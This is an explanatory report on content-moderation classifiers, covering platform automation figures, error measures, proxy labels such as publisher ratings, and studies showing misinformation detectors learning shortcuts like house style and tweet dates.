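# Gaming, drift and over-removal in content classifiers trained on proxy labels

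## How platforms use classifiers to act on posts

A content classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely a post is to break a rule or belong to a category such as spam, nudity or hate speech. Social media companies use classifiers because their staff cannot look at everything users upload. In the second quarter of 2026, users published more than 42.2 billion videos on TikTok, and the company removed about 188.3 million of them, according to figures from its enforcement report in allAfrica's *Kenya*. Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

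The target is the property a platform wants to detect, such as whether an image shows a naked adult or whether an article makes a false claim. A classifier cannot measure the target directly. It takes in the post's words, image or sound, often with some records about the account, and outputs a number. People at the company decide in advance what happens to a post at a given number.

### From upload to decision

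For example, a user might write after a flood, "Don't drink the tap water in Millbrook, the reservoir is contaminated." On upload, software turns the words into a list of numbers, and a classifier for false claims about emergencies uses weights to combine them into a score between 0 and 1. To train the classifier, engineers collect old posts labeled 1 if they break the rule and 0 if they don't, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps until the scores are close to the labels. A high score therefore means that the post resembles posts labeled 1. A score of 0.8 means "80% likely to break the rule" only if about 80 of every 100 posts with that score do break it, which engineers have to check separately.

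A threshold is the score above which the platform acts, and one classifier can have several. Suppose the company in this example immediately removes posts that score above 0.95, sends posts between 0.80 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, puts a warning label on posts between 0.60 and 0.80, and takes no action on lower scores. The Millbrook post scores 0.84, so it waits for human review. Meanwhile, the company may reduce its reach, so that it stays on the author's page but the recommendation system shows it to few people or nobody. Companies can also block a post in a single country. Meta restricted over 27 million pieces of content under local laws in the second half of 2025, partly through automatic blocks.

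The reviewer reads the post, compares it with the written rule, and removes, labels or clears it. Reviewers also receive posts that users have reported. At TikTok, specialists handle the more complex and disputed cases, including videos that users have reported, according to 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*, which relays the company's press service. Few of TikTok's removals now follow a user report. Of the videos it removed in the second quarter of 2026, 99.5% came down before anyone had reported them, and 92.7% within a day of posting.

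If the company removes the Millbrook post, its author can appeal, and a person or a second system reviews the decision. For appeals against disabled accounts, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reserves the final decision for people. Appeals correct only wrongful removals, because a user whose harmful post scored too low has no reason to complain. The company learns of that error only if another user reports the post or a later check finds it.

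### The basic error measures

Suppose a company runs a classifier on 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the rule, and the classifier flags 120. A confusion matrix sorts the posts by whether the classifier flagged them and whether they break the rule.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives, TP) | 40 (false positives, FP) | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 860 (true negatives, TN) | 880 |
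| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really have the target property: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 120, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of posts with the target property that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of posts without the target property that the classifier flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 40 / 900, or 4.4%.
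- Prevalence is the share of all posts that have the target property: (TP + FN) / all posts = 100 / 1,000, or 10%.

Changing the threshold improves some of these measures and worsens others. If the company raises it, the classifier might flag only 70 posts, of which 60 break the rule. Precision rises to 86% and the false positive rate falls to 1.1%, but recall drops to 60%, so 40 harmful posts stay up instead of 20. Prevalence stays the same because it depends only on the posts. The table uses a prevalence of 10% to make it easy to read, but that is far too high for most real rules. Meta reports a prevalence of 0.15% to 0.16% for violent and graphic content on Facebook at the end of 2025. Meta counts views of content, so widely seen posts weigh more.

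Meta announced that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that users produced in a quarter, and called this measure "enforcement precision". The figure is close to a false positive rate, because Meta divided by everything that users posted, whereas precision usually divides by the posts that the classifier flagged. In the table above, the classifier wrongly flags 4% of all posts, yet a third of the posts it flags are innocent. Nobody can work out the precision from Meta's figure without also knowing how much Meta removed.

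A confusion matrix also requires somebody to know which posts really break the rule. Companies approximate this by having people label a sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) describes prevalence estimates of this kind and mentions that better training of the labellers had raised the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed this apparent rise of about half to changes in reviewer training and review workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta has said that it will use AI in these measurements from its next reports on. If the measuring system and the enforcing system then make the same mistake about a kind of post, the mistake will not appear in the matrix.

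### What is different about misinformation

A reviewer who knows the rule on nudity can decide most cases by looking at the picture. The hard cases, such as a painting or a photograph of breastfeeding, depend on what the rule means. For spam, the evidence is in the platform's own logs, for example when one account posts the same link 500 times in an hour. Even subtle fraud can leave similar traces. Meta (2026) cites a fake online shop that its newer systems caught from the combination of a genuine logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. It also cites a stolen account that the systems detected from the combination of a login from a new place, a new password and edits to the profile.

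The Millbrook post is misinformation if the reservoir is clean, but a reader can't tell that from the text alone. The same words can be true of one town but not another, or true on Monday but false by Friday, once the water company has flushed the pipes. On the first evening, nobody may know whether the post is true, because the laboratory has not finished its tests. A classifier that scores the post within seconds of upload does so before the relevant fact is on record anywhere, and a reviewer in another country is hardly better able to judge it.

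A classifier can use features that tend to accompany false claims, such as an alarmed tone, a missing source or a topic that attracts rumours. It can also compare a post with claims that fact-checkers have already rejected. This is much more reliable, because the classifier only has to judge whether two claims are similar, not whether a claim is true, but it works only for claims that somebody has already checked. A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, has learned many facts from its training text and can use a search engine if its operator provides one. This helps with an old myth about vaccines but does little for a claim about what happened at a reservoir yesterday.

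Training a classifier also requires someone to establish whether each example is true. This is slow and expensive, so developers often train on a proxy label, a cheaper substitute such as a rating of the publisher.

Uncertainty about whether a post is true also affects the choice of action. If a platform removes a warning about unsafe water that turns out to be correct, people may drink the water. Wrongly adding a label or note does less damage than wrongly removing a post, but labelling a false post also does less good than removing it. Meta's crowd-sourced tool for adding notes is called Community Notes. In the second half of 2025, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took up the question of expanding the tool globally.

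### How far automation had gone by 2026

Much of the public data on moderation exists because the Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law, requires online services to publish figures on their moderation at least once a year, and very large platforms to do so twice a year. The first reports in a common machine-readable format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

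TikTok removed roughly 112 million items in the EU between July and December 2025, and its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, according to the trade outlet Global Dating Insights, which relayed the figures from TikTok's sixth DSA report. The total includes live streams, advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments. TikTok's worldwide quarterly reports cover only videos. IT-Online, a South African news site, published the totals for the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and allAfrica published those for the second quarter.

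| Quarter | Videos removed worldwide | Removed by automation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million | 87.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million | 96.7% |
| Q2 2026 | about 188.3 million | 183.3 million | 97.4% |

The 93.8% for Europe and the 97.4% therefore belong to different series, and the difference between them is not a trend. The worldwide series does jump by almost ten percentage points in one quarter. New systems could have caused this, but so could a change in what TikTok counts as automation, and the totals are not enough to tell which. The totals also cover only removals. A share of 97.4% means that people made very few of the decisions to take a video down. It does not measure how many of those decisions were right, or how many violating videos stayed up.

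TikTok reported 3,738 human moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). That is a drop of about 41%, although the number had risen by 64 since the previous half-year.

Meta's recent change came later in the pipeline. Its automated systems had long checked posts first and referred some cases to human reviewers. By June 2026, large language models had taken over about half of the requests for human review, and Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. These figures come from unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times, whose report is summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. They are not comparable with TikTok's because they cover cases that used to reach a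 person.

This is part of a wider change in the type of model. The older classifiers are small and specialised. Many are copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which engineers have trained on thousands of labelled posts to apply one rule quickly and cheaply. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradual move in recent years from BERT-based filters to moderators built on large language models. A large language model can handle many rules and languages, and some systems include the written policy in the model's input. Meta says its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. TikTok was still piloting large language models for moderation as of its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*. It is unclear how much of its present automation depends on them, because the 97.4% figure combines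 what the company calls "trend models and AI moderation".

Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company's moderation still combines large language models with older filtering and classification algorithms, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Large language models also need labels. Meta trained its own partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so its models may have learned those reviewers' habitual mistakes.

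Whether the new systems are better is in dispute. In May 2025, Meta claimed in its integrity report that large language models were starting to outperform people in a few policy areas, as noted by WYSU (2025), an American public radio station. In March 2026 the company promised to hand enforcement to the newer systems only where they had consistently beaten its existing methods in tests. It has since claimed, based on its own tests, that they make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. The first figure measures wrong decisions and the second resembles recall, but both are relative to human reviewers, so readers can't calculate precision or recall from them without the reviewers' own error rates.

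Some of Meta's staff disagree with the company. In The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one insider says that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that some teams are half their former size. These accounts come from a few unnamed people and include no error rate either. Meta rejects the criticism and points out that users can appeal.

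Both small classifiers and large language models can fail in three ways. Gaming occurs when people change a post to lower its score without removing the property the rule targets, as when a seller of illegal drugs replaces the product's name with an emoji. Drift occurs when content, its relation to the labels, or the rules change over time, making a fixed classifier less accurate. Over-removal occurs when a platform removes or restricts posts that its own rules, correctly applied, would allow, such as a true warning about the water in Millbrook.

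## Proxy labels and how they differ from the target

A proxy label is one that engineers use in place of the target because it is cheaper or already available. For instance, if the Millbrook post linked to a news site, they might label the post with the site's reliability rating.

Let x be everything the classifier receives about a post. Let Y be 1 if the post has the target property and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y' be the post's label in the training data. Training adjusts the model until its score is close to P(Y' = 1 | x), the probability that a post with features x carries the label. The platform wants P(Y = 1 | x), the probability that such a post has the target property. More training data brings the score closer to the first probability, not the second. Testing on new posts won't show the gap either if those posts carry the same kind of label.

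Social scientists have long studied this problem as measurement theory, which Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness*. They distinguish a construct, such as a teacher's effectiveness, from its operationalisation, the observable quantities and assumptions that people use to measure it. A measurement is reliable if similar inputs give similar results, and valid if it captures the construct. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 in a system based on pupils' test results and 96 the following year, which suggests that the system was unreliable. Proxy labels are often reliable but not valid. For example, a publisher's rating is the same every time somebody looks it up, but it may be wrong about the article.

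In a 2019 study that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted the cost of each patient's care. People with poor access to care cost less than equally sick people with good access, so Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. Only 18% of the patients that one model selected were Black, a much lower share than Jacobs and Wallach would have expected given the racial gaps in health in the United States. More accurate cost predictions would not have solved this, because cost was a poor proxy for need.

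### Where the labels come from

Publisher ratings come from organisations such as NewsGuard, whose journalists assess news sites, and Media Bias/Fact Check, a small independent team. Every article gets its site's rating, so true articles from unreliable sites and false articles from reliable ones are mislabelled. Labelling social media posts by the sites they link to can add another error. As Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (2022) point out in *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse*, a user can link to an unreliable site to contradict it.

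Fact-check verdicts are closer to the target, because somebody has examined the claim itself. But fact-checkers usually pick popular or relevant claims, so their verdicts cover an unrepresentative set. They mostly leave out opinion and speculation that nobody can verify. The verdicts also need converting into a yes or a no, which means deciding, for example, whether "half true" counts as misinformation. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, uses six grades from "true" to "pants on fire", while FEVER, a widely used research dataset, uses three, as Xiao and Mayer (2023) note in *SoK*.

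Some datasets mix these two sources. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) describes a common shortcut in which people check the false articles by hand and take the true ones from reputable publishers, or the other way round. Other datasets apply the verdict on one claim to the whole article, including claims that nobody checked.

User reports are plentiful, but whether a post gets reported depends on who sees it and what they think of it. A false post may get no reports if everyone in the group believes it, and a true post about a divisive subject may get hundreds. In a survey of 15,000 people, Gummadi and colleagues found several biases in how people judge the truth of news stories. They also note that most platforms use reports to decide which stories to fact-check first, so these biases can affect fact-check labels.

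For toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or threatening language, developers often pay several people to rate each comment and then take the average or the majority. The result measures how the comment struck those raters, who may not have seen the conversation around it or may not know the writer's dialect. Crowds can also rate whether content is true. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, measured their raters' political bias to estimate how it affected the reliability of the ratings. Crowd ratings can still be useful. In a survey that Rand (2020) ran with colleagues, 984 Americans trusted mainstream news sites much more than hyper-partisan or fake ones. But they were rating publishers, and a publisher's rating may be wrong for a particular article.

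Past enforcement decisions are the easiest labels for a platform to obtain, because it already has millions of them. Removed posts are labelled harmful and the rest harmless, which mislabels harmful posts that no reviewer or system examined, as well as posts that were wrongly removed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar fault in COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that led to no arrest. Enforcement decisions also reflect the rule in force at the time, which may since have changed.

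Finally, developers can give a large language model the written rule and a post, and use its answer as the label. This costs very little per post, and the model can apply the same instructions every time. But if it misreads a piece of slang, it will probably do so in thousands of posts, and a classifier trained on its answers will learn the same mistake. If the model learned from moderators' past decisions, as Meta's partly did, its labels are a proxy for another proxy. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the framework of Jacobs and Wallach to assess language models that researchers use as judges by the same standards as other measuring instruments.

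### Random errors and disagreement about the rule

A tired annotator may click the wrong button. If such slips are independent, collecting more labels per post and taking the majority corrects most of them. For example, if five annotators each have an independent 10% chance of mislabeling a post, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time.

More labels don't correct an error that the label source makes every time. Jacobs and Wallach use height to show how this differs from random error. If someone measures a person many times with a ruler, the small errors go in both directions and the average approaches the true height. On dating websites, people overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more than women. Averaging a million such profiles gives a very precise figure that is too high. Publisher ratings have the same kind of error, because a true article from an unreliable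 site gets the wrong label however often somebody repeats the lookup.

Annotators can also disagree about the rule itself. Two careful annotators may understand a post the same way and still disagree over whether it is hate speech, because they define hate speech differently. Jacobs and Wallach call such a concept "essentially contested". Until the platform chooses a definition, the labels have no single Y to match. A majority vote picks the definition most common among the annotators, which may not be the one in the platform's policy. Misinformation has the same problem. Verhoeven and colleagues found that some datasets deliberately include satire and propaganda while others deliberately leave them out.

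Slips, disagreement about the rule and proxy error each need a different check. Asking an annotator to label the same posts again after a month exposes slips. Comparing annotators who are each consistent in their own answers exposes disagreement about the rule. Finding proxy error requires properly establishing the target property for a sample of posts and comparing the results with the labels. This last check takes the most work, and people use a proxy to avoid that work.

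### When wrong labels do little harm

Under one condition, a classifier can learn from wrong labels and still rank posts correctly. Let a be the share of posts with the target property that the labels miss, and b the share of posts without it that the labels wrongly mark. Suppose that these rates are the same for every kind of post, so that errors depend only on the true class. A post can get the label 1 by having the property and escaping a miss, or by lacking the property and getting a false label. Adding the two gives:

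P(Y' = 1 | x) = (1 − a) · P(Y = 1 | x) + b · (1 − P(Y = 1 | x))

Collecting the terms in P(Y = 1 | x) gives:

P(Y' = 1 | x) = (1 − a − b) · P(Y = 1 | x) + b

The score is a straight-line function of the probability that a post has the property. If a + b is below 1, the line slopes upwards, so posts more likely to have the property score higher. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, posts with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having the property score 0.17, 0.45 and 0.73. These scores are closer together than the true probabilities but in the same order. If a + b equals 1, the line is flat and every post scores b. If a + b is above 1, the line slopes downwards and the ranking is reversed.

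Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, devised ways to correct for this kind of error during training. Their methods reached over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset in which 40% of the labels were wrong. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, showed that engineers can train a classifier to rank posts well, as measured by AUC, without knowing a or b. AUC is the probability that a random post with the property scores higher than a random post without it.

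The old threshold can still be wrong even if the classifier ranks posts correctly. In the example above, a post with a 50% chance of breaking the rule scores 0.45, and a post that certainly breaks it scores only 0.8, so a platform that removes posts scoring above 0.95 would remove nothing. To set the threshold properly, the platform needs to know a and b or have a sample of correctly labelled posts.

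The guarantees get weaker if the error rates vary from post to post. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, replaced a and b with rates a(x) and b(x) that depend on the post's features. If the two rates are equal for each post and always below one half, the best classifier with a threshold of 0.5 is the same for labels with errors as for correct labels. This does not hold for other thresholds, and platforms often remove posts only at much higher scores. In general, the ranking of posts can also change, but it stays the same if errors are most common among borderline posts and some further conditions hold. Human annotators plausibly make errors in this pattern, since they find some posts harder than others.

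### Why publisher labels break the condition

Consider two publishers with 100 articles each. A rating organisation has judged one unreliable and the other reliable. The unreliable publisher has 30 false articles and the reliable one has 2.

| | False articles | True articles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher rated unreliable (label 1) | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Publisher rated reliable (label 0) | 2 | 98 | 100 |
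| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

A classifier that perfectly predicts the publisher label flags all 100 articles from the unreliable publisher. Measured against whether the articles are actually true, its precision is 30% (30 of 100 flagged articles are false) and its recall is 94% (it flags 30 of the 32 false articles). It also flags 70 of the 168 true articles, a false positive rate of 42%.

The example meets the condition only when the error rates are averaged over both publishers. Overall, the labels miss 2 of the 32 false articles, so a is 6%, and wrongly mark 70 of the 168 true ones, so b is 42%. The sum is 48%, well below 1. But the error rates are completely different at each publisher. Every article from the unreliable publisher gets the label 1, so a(x) is 0 and b(x) is 1. Every article from the reliable publisher gets the label 0, so these values are reversed. The sum is 1 in both cases,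 which is the flat line, so the label contains no information about which of a publisher's articles are false.

The classifier therefore gives the same score to the unreliable publisher's 30 false articles and its 70 true ones, and no threshold can separate them. It also ranks those 70 true articles above the reliable publisher's 2 false ones. Training on more articles labeled the same way would not fix either problem.

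The averages of 6% and 42% would apply to every article if true articles from the two publishers looked alike to the classifier, and false ones did too. The classifier would then have only signs of falsehood to rely on. In practice, though, articles usually carry traces of their publisher, such as a house style or favourite subjects, and a classifier can use these to predict the label.

Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, measured the mismatch, starting with 1,000 articles from February 2018. Half came from publishers that NewsGuard considered reliable and half from publishers that it did not. Two doctoral students in journalism, one of them a former fact-checker, examined the articles' individual claims. The team excluded neutral articles, unverifiable ones and a few other groups, which left 662 for the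 comparison.

| | Article false or partly false | Article mostly true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher rated unreliable | 118 | 250 | 368 |
| Publisher rated reliable | 72 | 222 | 294 |
| Total | 190 | 472 | 662 |

The publisher's rating matched the verdict on the article in 51% of cases, about as often as a coin toss would. As a detector of false articles, the rating would have had 32% precision and 62% recall. The precision is close to that in the invented example, but the recall is much lower because the publishers rated reliable had far more false articles than in the example. Only 12 of 76 articles from Bipartisan Report, which NewsGuard rated unreliable, were false or partly false, compared with 32 of 79 from News Busters, which it rated reliable.

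These numbers depend on how the team defined "false" and chose its sample. The team counted an article as false if it mixed true and false claims, for example through one exaggerated major claim or a misleading headline. Only 21 articles were mostly false. If the team had counted only those, the rating's precision could have been at most 6%. The sample was also balanced by design and covered ten days of partisan political news, so the 51% figure may not hold exactly for a platform's ordinary mix of articles. The expert labels are imperfect too. The coders' agreement on credibility was 0.73, compared with 0.91 for political leaning, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

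Sharma and colleagues reached a more favourable result when they compared publisher ratings with human labels on about 400 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The two were well correlated, but part of this agreement may come from their method. For 256 of the tweets, they looked for matches with fact-checked claims and with news stories from the Associated Press and NPR. They treated those two outlets' stories as reliable, so some of the "true" labels also rested on a publisher's reputation. Jacobs and Wallach warn about such comparisons, because two measures that share an assumption can agree and both be wrong. The subject may also matter. A site that campaigns against vaccines may be wrong about them in nearly every article, whereas a partisan political site mixes slanted stories with accurate ones.

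### How much depends on the list

Even people who accept publisher ratings have to choose whose ratings to use. Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020), in *Higher Ground?*, tested how much this choice matters. They collected five lists of fake news sites and three lists of mainstream ones, and applied all 15 combinations to the same set of tweets about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton from around the 2016 election. The share of news links that led to a fake news site ranged from 2% to 40% across the combinations.

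The lists had little in common. The shortest contained 175 sites and the longest 1,183. About half of all the sites appeared on only one list, and 5.7% appeared on all five. Much of the gap came from sites with a mixed record, which only some lists included. People shared these sites far more often than the average listed site. Without them, the range narrowed to between 1.3% and 20.1%, still about a 15-fold difference. The compilers disagreed partly about what counts as a fake news site, so better checking alone would not have made the lists match.

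Some results were much more consistent. All 15 combinations showed the share of fake news rising during the general election campaign, and they agreed on which topics fake news sites covered more heavily than mainstream ones. A researcher who studies broad trends can therefore use an imperfect list if its errors stay roughly constant. But the effect of political scandals on the share of fake news was positive with some lists and negative with others. Imperfect lists are a bigger problem for a platform that acts on single posts, because errors about individual articles do not cancel out for the people who wrote them.

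### The case for using proxy labels

The main argument for proxy labels is that the alternative is often a tiny dataset. Sharma and colleagues used ratings of about 1,500 sites to label more than 14,600 tweets, along with their replies and reposts. Their search based on 400 claims from fact-checkers and news agencies found 256 tweets. Publisher ratings can also be applied to a new subject immediately, while fact-checkers need time to work through it.

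Verhoeven and colleagues also argue that publisher labels allow more varied datasets. Datasets with expert labels tend to be small and to cover few publishers, a short period or a single event, and models trained on them do badly on anything else. A large collection with publisher labels can cover many years, topics and outlets. They found some early evidence that models benefit from this variety, and they consider expert labels too expensive for a dataset of realistic size. They therefore accept some error in the labels, at least for testing how well a model handles unfamiliar material.

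The quality of a proxy also depends on the target. In Park and colleagues' data, the publisher's political leaning matched the article's in 95% of cases, so labeling articles by publisher worked well for political leaning, although it failed for truth. If a platform wants to show people less from outlets that regularly publish fabrications, a publisher rating is close to a direct measure of the target. Some leading scholars of fake news define it by the publisher's intent and working methods rather than by the individual story. Problems arise when a platform trains a classifier on publisher ratings for this purpose and then uses its scores to decide whether a particular article is false.

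Sharma and colleagues use publisher ratings as provisional labels. They train a model on them and look for posts where the model is unsure, since those labels are more likely to be wrong. These labels are then corrected automatically or passed to a person. This limits expensive human review to a small part of the data. However, a model that has confidently learned to predict the publisher's rating will not be unsure about a true article from an unreliable site, so the method will miss that wrong label.

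## What misinformation classifiers learn from proxy labels

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the proxy label in the training data without bearing on the target. For example, if every article labelled true in a training set comes from one news agency, the agency's usual way of opening a story is a shortcut. It separates true from false in that set, but a false story can open the same way.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

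In the earlier example, two publishers have 100 articles each, of which 30 are false at the unreliable publisher and 2 at the reliable one. A classifier that detected false articles perfectly would match the publisher label on 30 articles from the unreliable publisher and 98 from the reliable one, or 64% of the 200. A classifier that detected only house style would match the label on all 200. Training adjusts the weights to match the labels as closely as possible, so it favours the second classifier. In Park and colleagues' sample of actual articles, the first classifier would have matched the label only 51% of the time.

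The algorithm gets there in small steps. In a simple classifier, each feature has one weight, and after each batch of posts the algorithm changes the weight of feature j in proportion to

Σ (Y' − s) · f_j

Here s is a post's score, Y' is its label, f_j is the feature's value, and the sum runs over the posts in the batch. If a feature accompanies the label in nearly every post, its weight moves in the same direction each time. Once that weight is large, the scores are close to the labels, so Y' − s is close to zero and the other weights hardly move. A subtler sign of falsehood that would help with a few difficult articles may never gain much weight.

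A classifier can also learn to treat topic and political leaning as signs of misinformation, as it can with house style. If the unreliable sites on a rating list often write about vaccines, the word "vaccine" raises the misinformation score of a true article about vaccines. If most of those sites are right-wing, the vocabulary of right-wing politics also raises a true article's score.

Classifiers can also learn shortcuts from metadata rather than the text. *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany, 2021) studied Twitter16, a widely used set of 818 tweets labelled true, false, unverified or not a rumour. Each tweet has an ID number that depends partly on its date. A classifier that used only the first three digits of the ID matched the best published results, presumably because tweets about the same story come from the same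 few days and share a label.

Held-out tweets from the same dataset have the same link between date and label, so researchers can detect a shortcut only with test data in which the shortcut no longer matches the label.

### How often research detects a stand-in

Xiao and Mayer reviewed 248 well-cited papers on misinformation detection, published between 2009 and 2024. About 60% of the papers on single claims and all the papers on whole articles used a stand-in for falsehood, such as the writing style, the source's reputation or other users' replies. The papers on networks of accounts all looked at how users interact and how posts spread, and a popular true story can resemble a rumour by these measures.

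Among the papers that reported performance, about 70% claimed more than 80% accuracy on at least one task. However, 42% of the article papers trained and tested their classifiers on the same news subject, such as the 2016 American election. Fewer than 10% of all methods were applied to current data, and fewer than 5% ran in real time. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, 2025) also warns that poor labels and accidental correlations in some datasets can make results misleading.

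The review covers academic work, and platforms may use better methods internally. Companies rarely publish their code or training data, so outsiders can't check. Xiao and Mayer also left a fuller study of large language models to later research.

### The house-style test

Xiao and Mayer then repeated three published studies. In the first, Nasir and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to separate true articles from false ones. The network reached 99.5% accuracy on ISOT, a dataset of 45,000 articles. Half of these articles are true, and all the true ones come from Reuters. On FA-KES, a set of 804 articles about the Syrian war, the network's accuracy was 52.1%, slightly worse than calling every article true.

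To see whether the network was relying on style, researchers collected 100 true articles each from Reuters and The New York Times in May 2023. They made half of each set false by swapping names, negating verbs and changing statistics, while keeping the style and tone.

| Test articles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reuters, all true | 72.7% |
| New York Times, all true | 67.3% |
| Reuters, half made false | 50.7% |
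| New York Times, half made false | 49.2% |

A classifier that ignores the edits should score about 50% on the half-edited sets. If it labels 73% of Reuters articles true, edited or not, it gets 73% of the unedited half right and 27% of the edited half, which averages 50%. Xiao and Mayer (2025), in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, confirm that changing the content while keeping the style did not change the network's classifications.

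The separate error rates published for this test are inconsistent with the accuracies. According to the error rates, the network called all 50 true articles in the half-edited Reuters set false. But those articles also belonged to the original set of 100, in which it got about 73 right, so it can't have got 50 wrong. The accuracies are therefore safer to use.

The test shows that the network did not respond to false content, but it does not prove that house style explains the near-perfect result on ISOT. The network did much worse on the new Reuters articles than it had on Reuters before, and the difference between its results for Reuters and The New York Times was not statistically significant. If it had simply recognised Reuters, it should have labelled nearly all the new Reuters articles true and clearly fewer of those from The New York Times. Some of the fall could be due to the length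 of the new texts, which were excerpts of 100 to 300 words, or to their subjects, which may have differed from those in the training data.

As with the Millbrook post, the text alone often can't show that an edited article is false. The network had no outside facts to compare the articles with, so its 99.5% score must have come mostly from features other than truth.

### Stand-ins for troll accounts and unreliable sites

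The second replication concerned TrollMagnifier, a system by Saeed and colleagues that looks for Reddit accounts resembling known Russian trolls. It uses six counts of an account's activity, such as the number of replies to known trolls. Xiao and Mayer reproduced the published results but found that only the number of comments on posts where known trolls had also commented consistently gave more than 60% accuracy. Ordinary users with the same interests comment on those posts too. A new group of trolls that avoids the known accounts would escape detection, and Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a fresh list of known trolls for each new task.

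The third study, by Baly and colleagues in 2018, trained classifiers to rate 1,066 news sites for factual accuracy and political leaning, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check. The full system used each site's articles and information about its Wikipedia page, social media accounts, web address and traffic. A classifier with only the article and Wikipedia text did about as well in 11 of 12 tests, and did better in five of the six tests of political leaning. Because the factual ratings were strongly correlated with political leaning, a classifier could predict many of them by recognising a site's politics.

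### Reversing a shortcut on purpose

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested shortcuts more directly by reversing them between training and testing. For example, most false items in the training set might have a negative tone and most true ones a positive tone, while in the test set it is the other way round. A classifier that relies on tone then does worse than guessing. For comparison, the team trained the same classifier on a random selection of the same size. They used DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and these are some of its results for tone:

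| Dataset | Accuracy, random training set | Accuracy, tone reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Pheme (tweets about news events) | 89.7% | 31.0% |
| Twitter16 | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| AntiVax (tweets about vaccines) | 96.1% | 90.2% |
| Kaggle2 (news) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GossipCop (celebrity news) | 47.6% | 57.1% |

The percentages suggest that some test sets were tiny. The Pheme figures are consistent with 26 and then 9 correct answers out of 29, and the GossipCop figures with 10 and then 12 out of 21. If the sets were that small, the rise for GossipCop could easily be chance, but the fall for Pheme is too large for that. The unchanged result for Kaggle2 shows only that the classifier did not need tone. It may have detected something related to truth or used a different shortcut that the team had not reversed.

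In a second experiment, the team had a large language model rewrite the items so that simple wording went with one label in training and the other in the test. Average accuracy across 16 datasets fell from 78.1% to 7.0% for BERT and from 80.2% to 6.4% for DeBERTa. When they manipulated tone in the same way, DeBERTa became up to 26.7% more accurate at classifying sentiment in unrelated texts, without being trained for it. The classifiers also became more confident as their accuracy fell, which matters to platforms because raising the confidence threshold does not protect users against confident mistakes.

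The experiment's artificial shortcuts were much stronger than most real ones, so the fall of 70 percentage points is not an estimate of what would happen on a platform. The experiment does show that the classifiers will learn an irrelevant feature if it predicts the label well enough.

### Testing on unfamiliar publishers, topics and years

Verhoeven and colleagues used more natural conditions for their benchmark, misinfo-general. It contains 4.2 million English-language articles that 488 publishers put out between 2017 and 2022. They started with 7.2 million articles from an existing collection and removed duplicates and damaged texts. They also masked web addresses and publishers' references to themselves, which a classifier could use as shortcuts.

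The labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as of October 2024. Articles count as unreliable if their publisher is listed as questionable, satire, or a source of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, and as reliable otherwise. The benchmark therefore measures how well a classifier predicts a publisher's rating. The team accepts this because they assume that content changes that make publisher labels harder to predict would also make false articles harder to detect.

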